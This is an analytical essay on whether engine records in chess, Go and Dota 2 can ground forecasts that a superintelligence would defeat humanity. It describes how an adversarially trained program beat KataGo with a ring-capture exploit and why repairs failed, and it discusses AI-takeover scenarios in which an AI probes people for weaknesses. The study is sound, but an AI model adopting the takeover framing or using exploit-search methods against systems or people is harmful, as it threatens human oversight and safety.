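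The same handicap can therefore produce very different results against different engines. With an extra queen, titotal beat Stockfish easily. But in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Kaufman, who runs the odds bots, writes that a person needs to be close to International Master strength just to break even in blitz with the Leela bot that starts without its queen. The two engines' ordinary ratings don't show this difference. They are rivals in ordinary chess, and Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists Leela as runner-up to Stockfish in several engine tournaments.

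Thinking time also has a large effect. In the Jerusalem tournament, Leela started without a rook against players who had 90 minutes each, competed for prize money and were supervised to prevent cheating. Its results corresponded to a rating of 2321. Against grandmasters from the world's top 50, mostly in three-minute games, its rating with the same handicap was 2909. Leela also played at blitz speed in Jerusalem, so the gap of almost 600 points comes mainly from its opponents having longer to think. Kaufman says the usual estimate for the difference between blitz and slow chess is about 500 points. Many of the Jerusalem players were also young and probably better than their ratings, which would make the true gap somewhat smaller.

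People who build or play against these bots have struggled to predict their results. When the rook-odds bot appeared in February 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* (2024) forecast a strength of 2300 to 2500 on FIDE's scale in rapid games. By the end of 2025, according to Kaufman, it was beating grandmasters in rapid by significant margins. The developers had improved it a great deal by then, so the forecast may have been right for the original program, but it soon stopped applying to the bot people were playing. Nakamura also misjudged a handicap. After losing a blitz match 14–2 with an extra knight, he expected an extra rook to help him much more than it did. He lost the match with the extra rook too, by 9.5–4.5, according to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

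In the March 2026 challenge, Leela gave up its queen and its opponent gave up only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to win more games than they lost over 30 consecutive games. Several grandmasters failed before Xiong succeeded, despite a losing record on his first day. Kaufman then set up a similar challenge in which Leela would play without its two knights. He thought this was a slightly larger handicap and expected only a player of about Xiong's class to win the prize, but added that he could be wrong. An International Master who had failed to beat the queen-for-knight bot had just convincingly beaten the bot without knights in test games.

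The forecasters in these cases needed to see results from games in which one side started without a knight before they could predict such games with much accuracy, even though the rules of chess were unchanged and they knew the players and the engines well.

The odds results still strengthen the evidence that modern engines remain better than people at ordinary chess. A grandmaster who loses a blitz match despite having an extra knight would presumably do no better without it. The evidence is thinner for slow games at the highest level. Benjamin won his slow match with an extra knight, and *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* describes the match as close.

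### What this does to the objection

The forecast that Stockfish would beat Carlsen is also an extrapolation, so a forecast about superintelligence can't be dismissed just because no superintelligence has ever fought humanity. A narrower objection is that the chess forecast rests on measured comparisons. It starts with engines that beat Adams and Kramnik, and each later step compares two programs at the same game. When a ranking was wrong, as with Stockfish 10 and 11, testers could find the mistake by having the two programs play. To argue the same way about a superintelligence, a forecaster would need results from an earlier contest between AIs and people, a series of measured comparisons leading from those AIs to the superintelligence, and evidence that all of them tested the abilities that would decide a conflict with humanity. The odds games suggest that the last requirement is hard to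 meet, because removing a single knight was enough to make most commentators back the side that lost the match 5–1.

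## When has a strong record failed to predict the next result?

An odds game changes the starting position, so it is not very surprising that results from ordinary games predict its result poorly. But a record can also mislead when the game is the same and only the opponent is new. The best-documented case comes from Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Each tries to enclose territory and to capture the other's stones by surrounding them.

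KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go engine. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates its rating at about 4500 when it searches 512 positions before each move, more than 600 points above the best human player's. Like the ratings that compare Stockfish with people, this estimate depends on a chain of games between programs and assumes that results are transitive. The researchers then trained a program that beat KataGo even when KataGo ran at much stronger settings, although the program could barely play Go.

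### How a novice-level program beat KataGo

Programs like KataGo learn by playing against themselves. Wang and colleagues' attacking program instead played about a million games against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from the attacker's moves. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the numbers inside it. The attacker started against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it was winning more than half its games. Once it reached the newest version, the researchers gradually let KataGo search more positions per move.

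The researchers' first attacker won through something close to a loophole. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game with the attacker ahead under the scoring rules used in computer Go. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, the attacker lost every game.

The researchers trained a second attacker against the patched program, and it won in a different way. It places a small group of stones that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. In one game they analysed in detail, the researchers thought that someone who had been playing for only a few months might have seen how to save the ring.

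More search made KataGo harder to beat, but not by enough:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo needs more than an hour per move to search 10 million positions on a powerful home computer. The researchers took five positions in which KataGo had blundered after searching a million positions, and let it search a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five.

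The attacker played badly against ordinary players. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it. The team then put it on an online Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. That rating would have made it a huge underdog against KataGo.

People can use the ring attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 out of 15 against the strongest bot available on the server, without computer help during play. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* places him one level below the top amateur rank. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people later used ring attacks against several other top Go programs.

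### Why the repairs did not hold

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started a small fraction of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker then lost all 50 of its test games against one of the new versions. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the repaired program, and the attacker then won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three repairs. The first was Wu's, which by then covered many more ring positions. The second put KataGo through nine rounds of training, each against a newly improved attacker. The third was a new program built around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. Wu had suggested that KataGo's type of network might judge groups of stones by a local rule that fails on large ones.

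They then trained a new attacker against each repaired program. The table shows the results when the defending program searched 65,536 positions per move. The figure for December 2023 comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), the researchers' own summary of the work.

| Repaired program | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 42% |
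| Program with a vision transformer | 78% |

All four attackers still used rings, but with different shapes and sizes. A person who can defend against one version can almost certainly defend against them all, but the programs did not generalize this way. Another attacker found a new trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. It won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions, but did much worse when KataGo searched more.

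The repairs did make attacks harder. One attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the nine-round version of KataGo, beat that version in 81% of games at 512 positions but in only 4% at 4,096. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, also reports that defending against any one fixed attack was quick and easy, but defending against an attacker that could keep learning was hard.

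As the transformer program trained, it got better at ordinary Go but also became more vulnerable to the original ring attack. It later played three games against professionals and won two. In the game it lost, its opponent chose a notoriously difficult opening. Early versions of KataGo had also misplayed that opening, until Wu added positions from it to the training. The same professional agreed to avoid the opening in their next game, and the program won.

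### The team that beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row

OpenAI Five was a program that played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. Later that month, OpenAI let the public play against it for four days. This was partly to look for exploits, according to PCGamesInsider.biz's *Over 99 per cent of players couldn’t beat OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot*.

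Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that the bot lost only 42 competitive games, a win rate of 99.4%. People abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, according to Packt Hub, but leaving those out lowers the rate only to 99.0%. Player.One reports that humans took 459 games to get their first win, and that 22 teams won at least once.

OpenAI's Dota 2 bots won 7,215 games against humans and lost 42, so a forecaster who knew only that record would have given any human team about a 1% chance in its next game. But one team won ten in a row, which would happen about once in 100 billion billion attempts if its chance in each game were 1%. According to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*, this team consistently used split-pushing, a strategy in which players attack different parts of the map instead of fighting as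 a group.

GamesBeat gives a 24% win rate for human teams that won at least once. That figure overstates how good those teams were, because it leaves out every team that tried and never won. Even so, a team with a 24% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row less than once in a million attempts. ONE Esports also mentions allegations that some human players cheated, so some of the public results may be unreliable.

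OpenAI had seen something similar with an earlier one-on-one Dota 2 bot, which Sumail, a leading professional, called unbeatable. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* describes a live event where people played more than 1,000 games against the bot, trying to beat it any way they could. Three types of method worked. In one, the player repeatedly got the bot's computer-controlled soldiers to chase them, until dozens were following.

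### Positions that Stockfish misjudges

An engine can also keep beating everyone despite having a weakness. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives an example of a fortress, a defence that the side with extra pieces can't break through. White has the extra pieces, but Black can draw by moving the king back and forth for the rest of the game.

A person can see the draw at once, but Stockfish rates White as clearly winning. Its evaluation changes only when its search gets close enough to the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. According to the essay, Leela Chess Zero does no better. The writer constructed this position, but also recalls a puzzle in which the engine's supposedly winning line ended in a fortress. The engine rated that position as a draw only when the writer stepped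 through the moves. The writer remembers only one such case, so this is thin evidence about how often the problem arises in real games.

One reader comments that Stockfish's developers haven't fixed how it handles fortresses because fortresses are rare in their test games, and code that detects them hasn't added enough strength to justify the added complexity. The reader thinks it would be fairly easy to build a version that handled fortresses better but was slightly weaker overall.

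Fortresses are much less useful to a human playing a chess engine than rings are in Go. The human would have to reach one against an engine that outplays them in almost every other kind of position, and would then get only a draw.

### Why more wins would not have revealed the weakness

KataGo's training included about 57 million games, mostly against itself, but the kind of ring the attacker builds is normally very rare. The people it beat also hardly ever built such rings. OpenAI Five's average came mostly from games against teams that had not found a strategy that worked, and Stockfish's developers test it in games where fortresses seldom matter. In each case, the record was accurate about the opponents and positions it covered, but these included very few that exposed the weakness.

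Suppose a program loses to one strategy in 10,000 and beats all the others. It will win 99.99% of its games against opponents who choose their strategies at random, but an opponent who finds the losing strategy will win every game by repeating it. Another 100,000 wins against opponents who play normally would raise the lower bound on the program's win rate against them, but would not make it any safer against someone looking for the flaw.

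Game theorists measure this kind of risk by a player's exploitability, which is how much better the best possible opponent would do against that player than against perfect play. An Elo rating describes average results against the players in a pool, so a player can have a high rating and still be highly exploitable. Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for a game as large as Go. A successful attack puts a lower bound on a program's exploitability, but a program that withstands one attack may still lose to a better one.

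KataGo had this weakness even though there was some reason to expect that it would not. In theory, an idealized form of learning by self-play ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Researchers had also argued that results in games like Go become more transitive as players improve, and KataGo was far better than any human.

### Could humanity find a weakness in time?

A defender of the chess comparison can accept all of this and still expect humanity to lose. KataGo came out in 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts practised with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited the ring weakness before their work. The flaw was presumably there for much of that time, yet a prediction that KataGo would beat its next human opponent would nearly always have been right.

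Finding the flaw also took a lot of computing. Training the attacker took the equivalent of about six years on a single V100, a chip widely used in AI research. Tseng and colleagues note that the attacker made little progress for the equivalent of several hundred V100 days, then suddenly improved. Someone running that search could not have known whether it was close to succeeding or would never succeed.

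Humanity might get only one attempt in the decisive contest, and a superintelligence could keep changing while people look for its mistakes. Tseng and colleagues suggest that continuing to learn while an attacker searches might help protect Go programs. The match between OpenAI Five and OG shows that a short contest can reveal little about a program's weaknesses. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OG, the world champions, tried to exploit those weaknesses. OG lost both games, but at least one team later found a way to win repeatedly, after the program had been open to thousands of attempts.

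The amount of computing needed to find an exploit can fall, which weakens the point about computing. An earlier version of the Go attacker used about half as much computing and still won 94% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a faster way to find situations in which game-playing programs fail, without training a new opponent. But defenders can also run such searches and repair the weaknesses they find.

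The million games could also be against an opponent other than the final one. Pelrine learned the attack from game records. The attacking program won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other very strong Go programs that it had never played before. People might discover a superintelligence's weaknesses by practising on a copy or on a similar, less capable system before any conflict began. But such weaknesses don't always carry over. The attack that beat the newest KataGo worked poorly against a much earlier version, and an attack on that early version worked poorly against later ones.

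Practice in Go also has the advantage that the board is the same in training as in the real game, and the rules determine who won. Nobody has an accurate simulation of a conflict over control of the future, so people could practise only on parts of it. They might find that an AI can be fooled in some test and still not know whether the same trick would work in a real conflict.

The Go results limit how confident a forecaster can be. Suppose a record implies that the weaker side has a one-in-a-million chance of winning. If there is also a 1% chance that the weaker side has found an exploit that wins nine games out of ten, its overall chance is about 0.9%, or 9,000 times higher. To keep the one-in-a-million figure, a forecaster needs some reason to think that the weaker side has no exploit, and many wins over other opponents do not provide one. But the stronger side is still a 99% favourite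 in this example. A flaw makes an upset likely only if the weaker side has a good chance of finding and using it. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so the same exploit rate may not apply elsewhere.

An AI could also search for weaknesses in people. Humanity has survived many dangers, but few came from an opponent looking for its weak points, and none from one with the abilities of a superintelligence. The Go attacker won because it had searched KataGo's play for mistakes, while KataGo had not studied its opponent. If a superintelligence could study people more closely than they could study it, the KataGo case would be a better model of how humanity might lose than of how it might win.

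## Could people tell that machines would win before they had won?

Until February 1996, no computer had beaten a reigning world chess champion in a normal tournament game. Anyone who predicted before then that machines would overtake the champion had no such win to point to. Someone forecasting the decisive contest today is in roughly the same position. People made many of these chess predictions over four decades, and the obvious date to score them against is May 1997, when Deep Blue won its rematch with Kasparov. Some missed by a couple of years and others by decades.

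### Theories, bets and champions

In a 1957 speech, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. He and his co-author, Allen Newell, were among the founders of AI research, and they published the speech in 1958. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints extracts that include their reasons. They believed they had the elements of a theory of how people solve problems for which no reliable procedure exists, and that any large, fast computer could run programs based on it. Simon admitted that working examples were "still very few". His main example was a program he had written with Newell and J. C. Shaw to prove mathematical theorems. On chess, he could say only that several computers could play at a rudimentary level.

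*A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), by the builders of Deep Blue's predecessor Deep Thought, says that nobody managed to program a machine to follow the rules of chess until 1958. By Simon's ten-year deadline, the best program had only recently reached the standard of an average tournament player, and the prediction came true 30 years late. In a 1998 email exchange with Rapaport (*citation needed for your prediction about chess*), Simon called the speech's predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again for the same reasons. He was right that a computer would do it, but his theory gave him no way to tell whether it would take ten years or forty.

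Chess players' predictions were no better. Winter's *Chess and Computers*, a collection of historical notes, describes a 1963 discussion on Moscow television about whether the world champion in 2000 would be a man or a machine. The grandmaster Yuri Averbakh thought that machines would be able to compete with grandmasters in about 35 years. Vasily Smyslov, a former world champion, compared chess to music and argued that no machine could play it better than a person. That year the American writers Horowitz and Rothenberg expected humans to keep the title "for centuries to come", unless someone built a fantastically fast computer, as someone later did.

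In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish International Master, bet the AI pioneer John McCarthy that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. Other researchers later joined McCarthy's side. According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, Levy saw no point in playing a formal match before 1977 because the programs were too weak. He won the bet in 1978 against a program called Chess 4.7, although the Chess Programming Wiki records that he drew the first game and lost the fourth.

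By 1968 programs had started playing against people, so Levy's forecast, unlike Simon's, could rest on those games. The best programs were about as good as an average tournament player, who was rated around 1500. An International Master is usually rated about 2400. For McCarthy to win his bet with Levy, programs had to gain about 90 points a year. Communications of the ACM gives a rating of about 1600 for a leading program in 1970, so they were not close to that pace. In 1973 Levy wrote that he would win even if the bet ran for another ten years. He was right about that too, but only just, since Chess for All Ages (2015) dates Deep Thought's 4–0 victory over him to December 1989.

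Despite his strength at chess, Kasparov was poor at forecasting how well computers would play it. In January 1988, when reporters asked whether a computer could defeat a grandmaster before 2000, he answered "No way." Ten months later the computer Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title. In a 1989 interview that Winter translates, Kasparov said, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" He argued that no program would have human intuition and imagination.

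Kasparov also argued that the very best players could prepare to exploit a machine's particular weaknesses. He told Hsu and colleagues that a machine searching a billion positions a second might beat most grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" The ring attacks on KataGo show that this is a reasonable idea. The 1997 match hardly tested it, since Kasparov could not study Deep Blue's recent games. Grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who had expected Kasparov to win easily, wrote in *The implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (Simon and Seirawan, 1997) that Kasparov had played without understanding the machine's weaknesses. Still, Seirawan thought the defeat was inevitable, whether it came in 1997 or 2007.

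### From search depth to a date

A forecaster can also measure how quickly machines are improving and estimate when they will catch up. The simplest way is to plot the best program's rating each year and extend the line. Levy did this in 1986 with ratings from 1967 to 1985, and his forecast was three years too early. His line reached the world champion's level in 1994, according to *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), an online discussion that cites a book by Levy and Monty Newborn.

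A trend on a graph is not by itself a reason to expect the next point to follow it. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, had already looked for a cause. His chess machine, Belle, worked by trying its own moves, the opponent's replies, its own next moves and so on. Programmers call each move by one side a ply. In the late 1970s Thompson played Belle against an otherwise identical copy that searched one ply deeper, with 20 games at each of several depths. The 3-ply copy scored 4 points out of 20 against the 4-ply copy, and the 4-ply copy scored 5.5 against the 5-ply copy. Under Elo's formula, these scores correspond to rating gaps of about 240 and 170 points, though 20 games are too few to tell those two numbers apart.

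In a larger experiment, Thompson matched versions of Belle searching 4 to 9 plies, each against every other. An extra ply added about 250 rating points at first, but the gains shrank once Belle's rating passed 2000. Thompson later recalled that the curve was flattening but he could not tell where it would level off. He estimated that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies would be world class.

Searching one ply deeper takes about five or six times as much computing, even with the usual methods for skipping irrelevant moves. If a ply adds 250 points and takes 5.5 times as much computing, doubling the machine's speed adds about 100 points. This made the forecast fairly practical, because engineers had a much better idea of how fast computers would become than of how to teach them chess. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Thought's builders, told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that faster hardware was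 "an easy way to make progress".

Hsu and colleagues used this reasoning in October 1990 to predict how strong their next machine would be. Deep Thought searched about 750,000 positions a second and was performing at a rating of just over 2600. The new machine would be at least 1,000 times faster. Since each extra ply took about six times the work, it could search almost four plies deeper. They counted 200 points for each ply, which added nearly 800 points and gave a rating of about 3400. Kasparov's record was about 2900 on the scale they used. They concluded that speed alone would make the machine a serious challenger, and that with other planned improvements it might beat him "perhaps as soon as 1992".

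Pierre Nolot, who commented on the article for its French edition, noticed that this conclusion was much too modest. A player rated 3400 would crush Kasparov rather than just challenge him, winning 23 or 24 of 25 games by Nolot's reckoning. Alliot (1990), in *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)*, translated the comment for an online chess group, where Feng-hsiung Hsu replied that the 3400 came from "simple minded extrapolation" and that he and his co-authors had reservations about it. They therefore made a more cautious forecast than the number implied.

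They were right to doubt it. The machine wasn't ready until 1997, when Deep Blue searched 200 million positions a second rather than a billion. It was still about 270 times as fast as Deep Thought. By the same method, that speed should have made it more than 300 rating points stronger than Kasparov, with an expected score of about 86%, but it scored 58%. Six games are too few to show how strong Deep Blue was, but the result fits Thompson's finding that deeper search brings smaller gains. Thompson also tested Belle only against itself, and an extra ply may help less against a grandmaster than against a copy. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence champion, later compared his machine Hitech with a version stripped of most of its chess knowledge, and their curves of strength against search depth were very different.

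A cruder method, extending a straight line through past ratings, would have done better than the 1990 article's forecast. The best program's rating passed 2000 in 1979, and Deep Thought's was 2552 in 1990. A line through those two points rises 50 points a year, the same rate that Felten gives for several decades of computer chess in the Princeton CITP post, and reaches 2900 in 1997. This is weak evidence for the method, since it is easy to pick two points after seeing the answer, and Levy's line through earlier ratings gave 1994. But a straight line has the advantage of already including the delays, failed ideas and shrinking returns of previous years, whereas the 1990 forecast depended on new hardware arriving on time.

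### How the chess forecasts turned out

By the end of the 1980s, many people were making forecasts with access to much the same ratings. Berliner expected a machine stronger than Kasparov within three years, according to *‘Deep Thought’ in chess*, a newspaper column from early 1989. McCarthy, who had lost his bet to Levy, wrote in June 1989 that known techniques and faster hardware would plausibly produce a program able to beat the champion within ten years, probably on specialized chess hardware. He was right about both the timing and the specialized hardware.

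Levy and Newborn also asked 43 computer scientists and strong players at a 1989 tournament in Edmonton when a computer would become champion. One participant in the Phelps and Whitley discussion gives the mean answer as 2005, excluding those who said never, and thinks the median was about 2000. Levy answered 2014, twenty years later than the date his own graph had given, so he apparently didn't trust the graph.

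Two computer scientists expected machines to take longer to win because they knew in detail what the programs did badly. In Levinson, Hsu and colleagues' *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (1991), Jonathan Schaeffer argues that conventional methods would not be enough to win a match against the champion "for a long time to come". He points out that it was still very easy to set up positions that a program would not understand even at 1,000 times the speed. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the former computer champion Cray Blitz, had predicted 2000 in the Edmonton survey. By 1993 he had spent a couple of years working on how to tell when an isolated passed pawn is a strength and when it is a weakness. A human could usually tell, but his program could not, so he moved his forecast to between 2010 and 2020.

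Both men were probably right about the flaws, and Stockfish still evaluates fortresses incorrectly. But they overestimated how much the flaws would help an opponent who had to survive the machine's tactics for a whole game.

| Forecast | Main ground | Date given | Compared with 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Theory of problem solving | By 1967 | 30 years early |
| Horowitz and Rothenberg, 1963 | Judgment | Centuries away | Far too late |
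| Levy's graph, 1986 | Past ratings | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Berliner, 1989 | Deep Thought's progress | By 1992 | 5 years early |
| McCarthy, 1989 | Known methods, faster hardware | By 1999 | Correct |
| Edmonton survey, 1989 | Mixed | Mean 2005 | 8 years late |
| Kasparov, 1989 | Human imagination | Never | Wrong |
| Deep Thought's builders, 1990 | Speed and search depth | Perhaps 1992 | 5 years early |
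| Hyatt, 1993 | Flaws in programs' play | 2010–2020 | 13–23 years late |

The last column depends on what counts as the machines' victory. Deep Blue won one short match, on favourable terms, and engines scored slightly under half the points in the main matches up to the end of 2003. If victory means that engines were clearly stronger than the best humans, it came in about 2005. By that date, the survey's mean is exactly right, Levy's graph is 11 years early, and the forecast by Deep Thought's builders is 13 years early. The people in the 1993 discussion had already argued over whether the question meant winning a single game or a match, and one of them predicted 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match.

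Forecasts also tend to miss by fewer years when the event is near. Simon and Newell allowed ten years for something that took forty. Deep Thought's builders suggested about two years for something that took six and a half. Relative to the time remaining, they were wrong by a factor of about three, not much better than Simon and Newell's factor of four. Levy's graph was closer by this measure, with a forecast of eight years and an actual wait of eleven.

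### Go and poker

In Go, machines won sooner than experts expected. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, one of the best Go programs of its day, told Wired in 2014 that a program might beat a top professional on even terms in about ten years, though he said he didn't like making predictions. His estimate was sensible, because Crazy Stone had just beaten a strong professional, Norimoto Yoda, but only with a four-stone head start. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016.

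AlphaGo combined the search method that Crazy Stone used with large neural networks, and it improved far faster than earlier programs had. Lee misjudged it for a similar reason. AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and based on those games Lee expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. He may have been right about the October program, but he played a version with five more months of development and lost 4–1.

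In 2015 Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold 'em against four professionals. It lost about 9 big blinds per 100 hands. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. The same group returned in January 2017 with a new program, Libratus. Tuomas Sandholm, who led the group, said betting sites made Libratus a 4-to-1 or 5-to-1 underdog. Libratus won about 15 big blinds per 100 hands over 120,000 hands.

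The bettors presumably relied heavily on Claudico's defeat. But Claudico was a different program, and a single result can show how strong machines are but not how fast they are improving. Chess forecasters in 1990, by contrast, had more than twenty years of ratings.

### Did a shared scale help?

One explanation for the better chess forecasts is that humans and machines were already on the same rating scale. For decades, programs had lost to strong players and beaten weaker ones, and each result helped to show where they stood. Between 1988 and 1990, Deep Thought scored 50% in ten games against grandmasters and 86% in fourteen against International Masters, but Kasparov beat it easily in both of their games. These results were enough to show that it was a few hundred rating points below champion level.

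The history of chess forecasts fits this explanation fairly well. The forecasts that predicted a date within five years of 1997 were all made in the 1980s or later, when programs had been earning ratings for years. The best evidence comes from people who forecast more than once. McCarthy was badly wrong in 1968, when programs had barely begun to play people, and right in 1989. Levy's graph of ratings gave a date 14 years closer to the actual one than his personal opinion did.

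A rating scale also lets forecasters test their predictions before the final event, which Simon and Newell could not do in 1957. Steven Edwards, a participant in the Phelps and Whitley discussion, bet $50 in 1985 that a program would reach a rating of 2400 by the end of 1990. Hitech did it with about a year to spare, which showed him that programs were improving at least as fast as he had thought. He then staked his winnings on a program reaching world champion status by the end of 1995, but lost because Deep Blue's victory came 16 months after the deadline.

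But the scale was not enough to produce a good forecast. Kasparov and Hyatt both knew the ratings, as did everyone at a 1982 computer chess tournament. Newborn predicted there that a computer would be champion within five years, and Thompson thought it would take more than twenty, although both had done more than almost anyone to measure how speed and depth affect playing strength. Kathe and Dan Spracklen, who wrote chess programs for home computers, said fifteen years, which was exactly right, but there is no sign that they had better evidence than Newborn or Thompson. In Go, Crazy Stone's handicap showed how far behind the programs were, but Coulom's estimate was still about eight years too long because the rate of improvement changed.

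People could reliably use the shared scale to rule out some predictions, but not to predict when machines would win to within a few years. By 1988, it was no longer reasonable to say that a computer would not beat a grandmaster before 2000, or that champions were safe for centuries.

This weakens the objection from track records in one respect. A forecaster doesn't need to have seen a machine beat the strongest opponent, or even come close, if its results against weaker opponents in the same contest are improving. In the decisive contest, an AI can't work its way up through weaker opponents, because there is only one humanity. Individuals or companies could stand in for them only if success against those groups predicts success against everyone together. Even a good scale of opponents may give little warning. Machines took about 30 years to go from average tournament player to world champion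 in chess, but only two to go from needing a four-stone handicap in Go to beating Lee Sedol.

### The games that get counted

Chess, Go and poker are famous examples because machines won, which makes optimistic forecasts look better than they should. Suppose experts predict that machines will win twenty contests, and machines eventually win ten. Someone who studies only those ten will find that the experts were right about the winner every time and could have been wrong only about the date. Every prediction of "never" will look wrong, because the sample leaves out the contests where it was a good answer.

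Failed claims also tend to be forgotten. Winter reprints a magazine report from January 1952 about a 500-pound computer. One of its designers claimed it could play unbeatable chess. The head of a rival company offered to bet $1,000 that he could beat it over 20 games, but the challenge was declined, with the explanation that the machine was urgently needed for defence work. The designer's claim was 45 years too early, but few people count it among the forecasts of machine victory.

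A fairer test would include every prediction that someone made at one time, whether or not it came true. Simon's speech contained three others for the same ten years: that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, that one would write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs or qualitative statements about them. The music prediction is nearly impossible to score. A "competent judge" had already told Simon that pieces composed by a computer at the University of Illinois were aesthetically interesting, so a generous critic could have called the prediction fulfilled in 1957, while a strict one could have rejected it for decades. Games avoid such disputes because their rules determine who won. The forecasts that people can score therefore come mostly from contests with clear results and many rated players, where forecasting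 should be easier than elsewhere.

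## Can a definition, a proof or an understanding of the system replace a record?

By 1990, chess forecasters had never seen a machine beat the champion, but they could look up how machines did against grandmasters. Someone forecasting the decisive contest has no record that direct and needs another source of confidence. One might be the definition of "superintelligence", if the word already means something that would win. Another might be proof, which mathematicians have used to settle some games without relying on anyone's results. A third might be understanding, since people sometimes understand a system well enough to know what it will do the first time.

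### What the word includes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition of superintelligence, still quoted today, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997). He defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social ability. His definition allows for a single computer, a network of computers or even cultured brain tissue.

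Bostrom's definition excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he doesn't count them as intellects, and they are much worse than a single brain at many tasks. Nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. This matters to the forecast because the definition compares the AI with individual brains, while its opponent in the decisive contest would be humanity, with its companies, armies and scientific community. Even if an AI could outthink every person in practically every field, and so fit the definition, it wouldn't be clear that it could beat eight billion people working through the organizations they already have.

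In *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), a page on their book's site, Yudkowsky and Soares call an AI "superhuman" if it is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and working out what is true, even if top humans still beat it at a few tasks. A "superintelligent" AI is far beyond that. They assume that neither individuals nor real-world groups of people could compete with it "in any practically important domain". War and politics are such domains, so if a superintelligent AI in this sense fought humanity, humanity would lose, more or less by definition.

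Defining a word this way is fine, but it moves the uncertainty to whether a particular AI fits the definition. Elsewhere on the site for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare intelligence to a motor. A motor is anything that turns another form of energy into motion, whatever it has inside, and an intelligence is anything that predicts and steers. The obvious way to find out whether a strange object is a motor is to run it.

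Yudkowsky and Soares also judge intelligence by results in their own examples. They infer that almost nobody knows what most shares are worth better than the stock market does, because anyone who did could get extremely rich very quickly, and nobody has. Warren Buffett made $12 billion in six years from Bank of America, but they point out that he was predicting only one company. If "superintelligence" means something that gets certain results, a forecaster still needs results, or a good substitute for them, to know that an AI is superintelligent.

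They also remark that chess programs did not reach human level on any exact day, but had clearly passed it by the time they could easily beat the world champion. An AI that defeated humanity would just as clearly have passed human level, but people might not survive the defeat.

### The same word in two premises

The two meanings can make a forecast look better supported than it is. Consider this argument about some future AI:

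1. This AI is a superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence would defeat humanity in a conflict.
3. Therefore, this AI would defeat humanity in a conflict.

If "superintelligence" means an AI far better than people at solving problems, researchers could support the first premise by testing the AI on mathematics, programming and science. But the second premise is then a claim about how much problem-solving ability helps in a conflict, which needs separate evidence.

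If the word means an AI that humanity can't compete with in any important domain, the second premise is true almost by definition. The tests are then not enough to support the first premise, since an AI could pass all of them and still lose a war. Someone who defends the first premise with the tests and the second with the definition hasn't supported the conclusion, because the word means something different in each premise.

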